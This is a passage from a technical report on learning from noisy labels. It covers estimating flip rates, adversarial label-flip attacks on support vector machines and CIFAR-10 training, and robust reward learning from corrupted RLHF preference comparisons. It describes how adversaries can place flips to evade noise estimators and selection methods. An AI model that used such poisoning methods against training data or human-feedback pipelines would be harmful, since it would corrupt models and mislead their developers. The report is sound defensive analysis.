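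Suppose 70% of the labels at some input are positive. The true label could be positive with a flip rate of 0.3, or negative with a flip rate of 0.7. There could also be no corruption, if 70% of such cases really are positive. *Are Anchor Points Really Indispensable in Label-Noise Learning?* (2019) concludes that input-dependent noise is not identifiable from noisy examples without further assumptions. Assuming that a target function determines every true label rules out the no-corruption explanation, and capping the flip rate below one half rules out a negative true label. Since the estimate relies on assuming the cap, it can't be evidence for the cap.

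Trusted labels are the most direct remedy. Ma, Hou and colleagues use a set of 3,100 retinal photographs labelled by both community health workers and an expert panel. By Hoeffding's inequality, about 230 double-labelled images are enough to estimate an average error rate to within 0.1 with 98% confidence. Estimating the rates for 20 groups of patients with the same joint confidence takes about 380 images per group, or 7,600 in total. Even these group estimates wouldn't establish the maximum error rate over all inputs. If an attacker corrupts every label in a region containing 0.1% of inputs, an audit of 230 random images has a 79% chance of missing the region entirely.

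Repeated annotation exposes errors on which annotators disagree but misses errors they share. In CIFAR-10N, 60.27% of images had three identical labels but only 59.79% had three correct ones, so about 240 images had the same wrong label three times. Wei and colleagues note that three labels per image are also too few to estimate the error rate of a single image accurately.

Flip rates can be estimated from similar inputs instead of repeated ones. If two neighbours share a true label and a flip rate q, and their flips are independent, their observed labels disagree with probability 2q(1 − q). A disagreement rate of 32% means q is 0.2 or 0.8, and if q is capped below one half, it must be 0.2. When flip rates differ by class, pairs aren't enough to determine them. *Clusterability as an Alternative to Anchor Points When Learning with Noisy Labels* (Zhu, Song and Liu, 2021) proves that agreement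 among groups of up to three neighbours determines a unique table of flip rates. An adversary can defeat this approach by flipping every label in a region, because the neighbours there then agree and the estimated noise is close to zero.

Anchor points are inputs whose true class is known for certain. If flip rates depend only on the class, the noisy labels at an anchor point show the rates for its whole class. *Learning Noise Transition Matrix from Only Noisy Labels via Total Variation Regularization* (2021) explains that without anchors, several answers can remain even if we look for the cleanest true labels that fit the data. If rates depend on the input, an anchor shows only its own rates. *Part-dependent Label Noise* (2020) estimates the rates for other inputs by assuming that each input's table of flip rates is a weighted mixture of r basic tables, which requires at least r anchors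 per class. But anchors are usually clear examples, which honest annotators rarely mislabel. An adversary who leaves clear examples alone can make the estimated flip rates much too low for other inputs.

### Random and targeted flips at equal rates

*Adversarial Label Flips Attack on Support Vector Machines* (Xiao, Xiao and Eckert, 2012) compared four ways of choosing which labels to flip, using the same number of flips for each. The first chose labels at random. The second started with the examples nearest the classifier's boundary, like a careless annotator, and the third with those farthest from it, like a malicious one. The fourth searched for flipped labels that the original classifier fit very badly but a retrained classifier would fit well.

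On a simple artificial pattern with 100 training examples, 20 random label flips barely changed the error of a support vector machine, while 20 optimised flips raised it from 3.2% to 32.4%. The table shows the share of labels each strategy had to flip to raise the error to 50%, averaged over ten real data sets with 200 training examples each.

| Which labels are flipped | Linear boundary | Curved boundary |
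|---|---|---|
| Random | 42% | 27% |
| Nearest to the boundary first | 71% | 63% |
| Farthest from the boundary first | 28% | 17% |
| Optimised | 27% | 11% |

Errors near the boundary did less harm than random errors here, but in CIFAR-10N, human errors on hard images did more harm than random ones. A likely reason is that flips on both sides of a boundary largely cancel, while people tend to err in one direction. Wei and colleagues found that workers preferred "automobile" to "truck" and "horse" to "deer".

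Horváth, Sintorn and Singh (2026) used a much larger dataset and found a smaller difference for ordinary training. In *Rank-Variance Scores for Importance Sampling and Data Pruning under Label Contamination*, they flipped a quarter of the 50,000 training labels in CIFAR-10, choosing either random examples or the examples that would change a briefly trained network most (those with the largest gradients). The table gives accuracy on clean test images.

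| Training method | Random flips | Flips on large-gradient examples |
|---|---|---|
| All examples equally often | 77.7% | 74.9% |
| Large-gradient examples more often | 86.0% | 10.0% |
| Examples on which small networks disagree more often | 87.0% | 84.5% |

Targeting reduced the accuracy of ordinary training by only 2.8 percentage points. The attack targeted particular labels but replaced each with a random other class, so the false labels didn't consistently support the same wrong rule. It was therefore much weaker than the worst attack with the same budget.

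The second method is a standard way to speed up training, but with targeted flips, 83% of its training steps used false labels, and its accuracy fell to that of guessing among ten classes. The third method first trains three small networks and ranks the examples by difficulty in each. Examples with false labels tend to be among the hardest for all three, while the ranks of correctly labelled examples near a class boundary vary between networks. Favouring examples whose ranks vary therefore avoids most false labels.

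Selection can also remove the protection that random locations give. If 10% of labels are false at random and a learner keeps only the quarter of examples that look hardest, up to 40% of the remaining labels can be false. Horváth and colleagues found that a common rule of this kind reached 27.5% accuracy under 10% random flips, compared with 81.8% for a random quarter. A low β(x) in the collected data therefore doesn't guarantee a low β(x) in the data that remain after a selection that depends on the labels.

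The study refers to Huber's model, but its formal assumption lets the adversary see the data and then choose which fixed share of labels to corrupt. In this report's terms, that is nasty classification noise, with no cap on β(x), except that the adversary must choose before the small networks are trained. One test used an attack designed to evade the third method. It flipped the labels of the quarter of examples on which a separate network's confidence fluctuated most during training. The method still reached 87.4% accuracy, compared with 76.2% for ordinary training. The study didn't test an adversary with access to the small networks.

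The small networks were also used to estimate the corruption rate without trusted labels. All three gave a probability below one half to 23% of the labels, close to the true corruption rate of 25%. This works because false labels in these experiments were hard to fit, which is again an extra assumption. The assumption held on CIFAR-10N, and the selection methods beat random selection there, but on a set of food photographs with ambiguous labels, favouring examples with variable ranks did no better than choosing at random.

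### Preference labels for language models

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way to train language models, people compare two responses and the learner fits a reward function that predicts their choices. Even honest choices vary, so in the usual model a person prefers response A to response B with probability σ(Δ), where Δ is A's reward minus B's and σ is an increasing function with σ(0) = 1/2.

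If each choice flips at random with probability η, every preference moves towards one half but the order stays the same, as under uniform label noise. At η = 0.1, a true preference of 80% becomes 74%.

With the same coin, an adversary who sees each honest choice first can reverse close preferences, as it could for the patients with a 55% chance of illness. Capping the attack probability below one half therefore protects only clear preferences. At η = 0.1, those are the ones where the honest choice favors one option more than about 56% of the time.

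*Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (Ni and Lai, 2026) instead limits the adversary to flipping at most C of the K choices. The adversary sees each honest choice and can flip any of them, even using all C flips on one rare kind of comparison. The learner can't ask for the same comparison again, so it can't use a majority vote to correct the flips.

Their algorithm limits the influence of each comparison before its label arrives. If earlier data say little about the rewards involved, one false label could shift the estimate a lot, so the algorithm gives that comparison less weight. Each flip can then widen the margin of error by at most a fixed amount χ, and all flips together by at most χC. The total loss compared with the best policy, measured on the worst share α of outcomes, is at most of order:

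(d/κ)·√(K/α) + d·C/(κα)

Here d is the number of features that determine the reward, and κ measures how strongly choices respond to reward differences. With a fixed C, the average loss per comparison goes to zero as K grows. If the adversary can flip a constant share η of choices, C grows with K as ηK, and the bound on the average loss levels off at about dη/(κα).

Converting an attack probability into a budget C requires a safety margin. With 6,000 comparisons and an attack probability of 1 in 300, the adversary gets 20 chances on average, but C must be about 30 to cover the actual number of chances with 98% probability.

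Ni and Lai tested the algorithm on a small artificial problem with nine possible policies, not on a language model. With 20 flips in 6,000 comparisons, it lost about half as much as a version without the weights. Four attacks, one of them random, gave nearly the same losses, so the experiment doesn't show that targeting matters. For a learner that ignored corruption, the true reward fell outside the margin of error in all ten runs with 80 flips, or 1.3% of the choices. This learner sometimes lost less than the robust methods, so good performance would not have revealed that the margin was wrong.

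Assuming a flip probability for each comparison is reasonable for paid raters who receive comparisons at random, if the records show that they can't skip any. For votes that users volunteer, the only defensible assumption is a limit on the total number of corrupted votes.

### What the wrong model costs

| The learner assumes | In fact | Guarantee lost |
|---|---|---|
| One flip rate for all inputs | Rates vary, but stay below one half | Averages corrected by 1 − 2η match the clean ones |
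| β(x) below one half everywhere | Only the average has a cap | Clean error can go to zero; regression can recover w* exactly |
| Clean inputs | The attacker submits its own items | Regression error doesn't depend on the size of w* |
| Independent coins | One coin per annotator | More labels make failure ever less likely |
| At most C flips | More than C flips | The margin of error contains the truth |

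Assuming the worst also has a drawback. Blanc's randomised classifier halves the worst-case error of the best-fitting rule, but its guarantee doesn't fall to zero when a cap holds at every input. A learner should therefore choose the best-fitting rule if there is good evidence of random assignment, and the randomised classifier otherwise.
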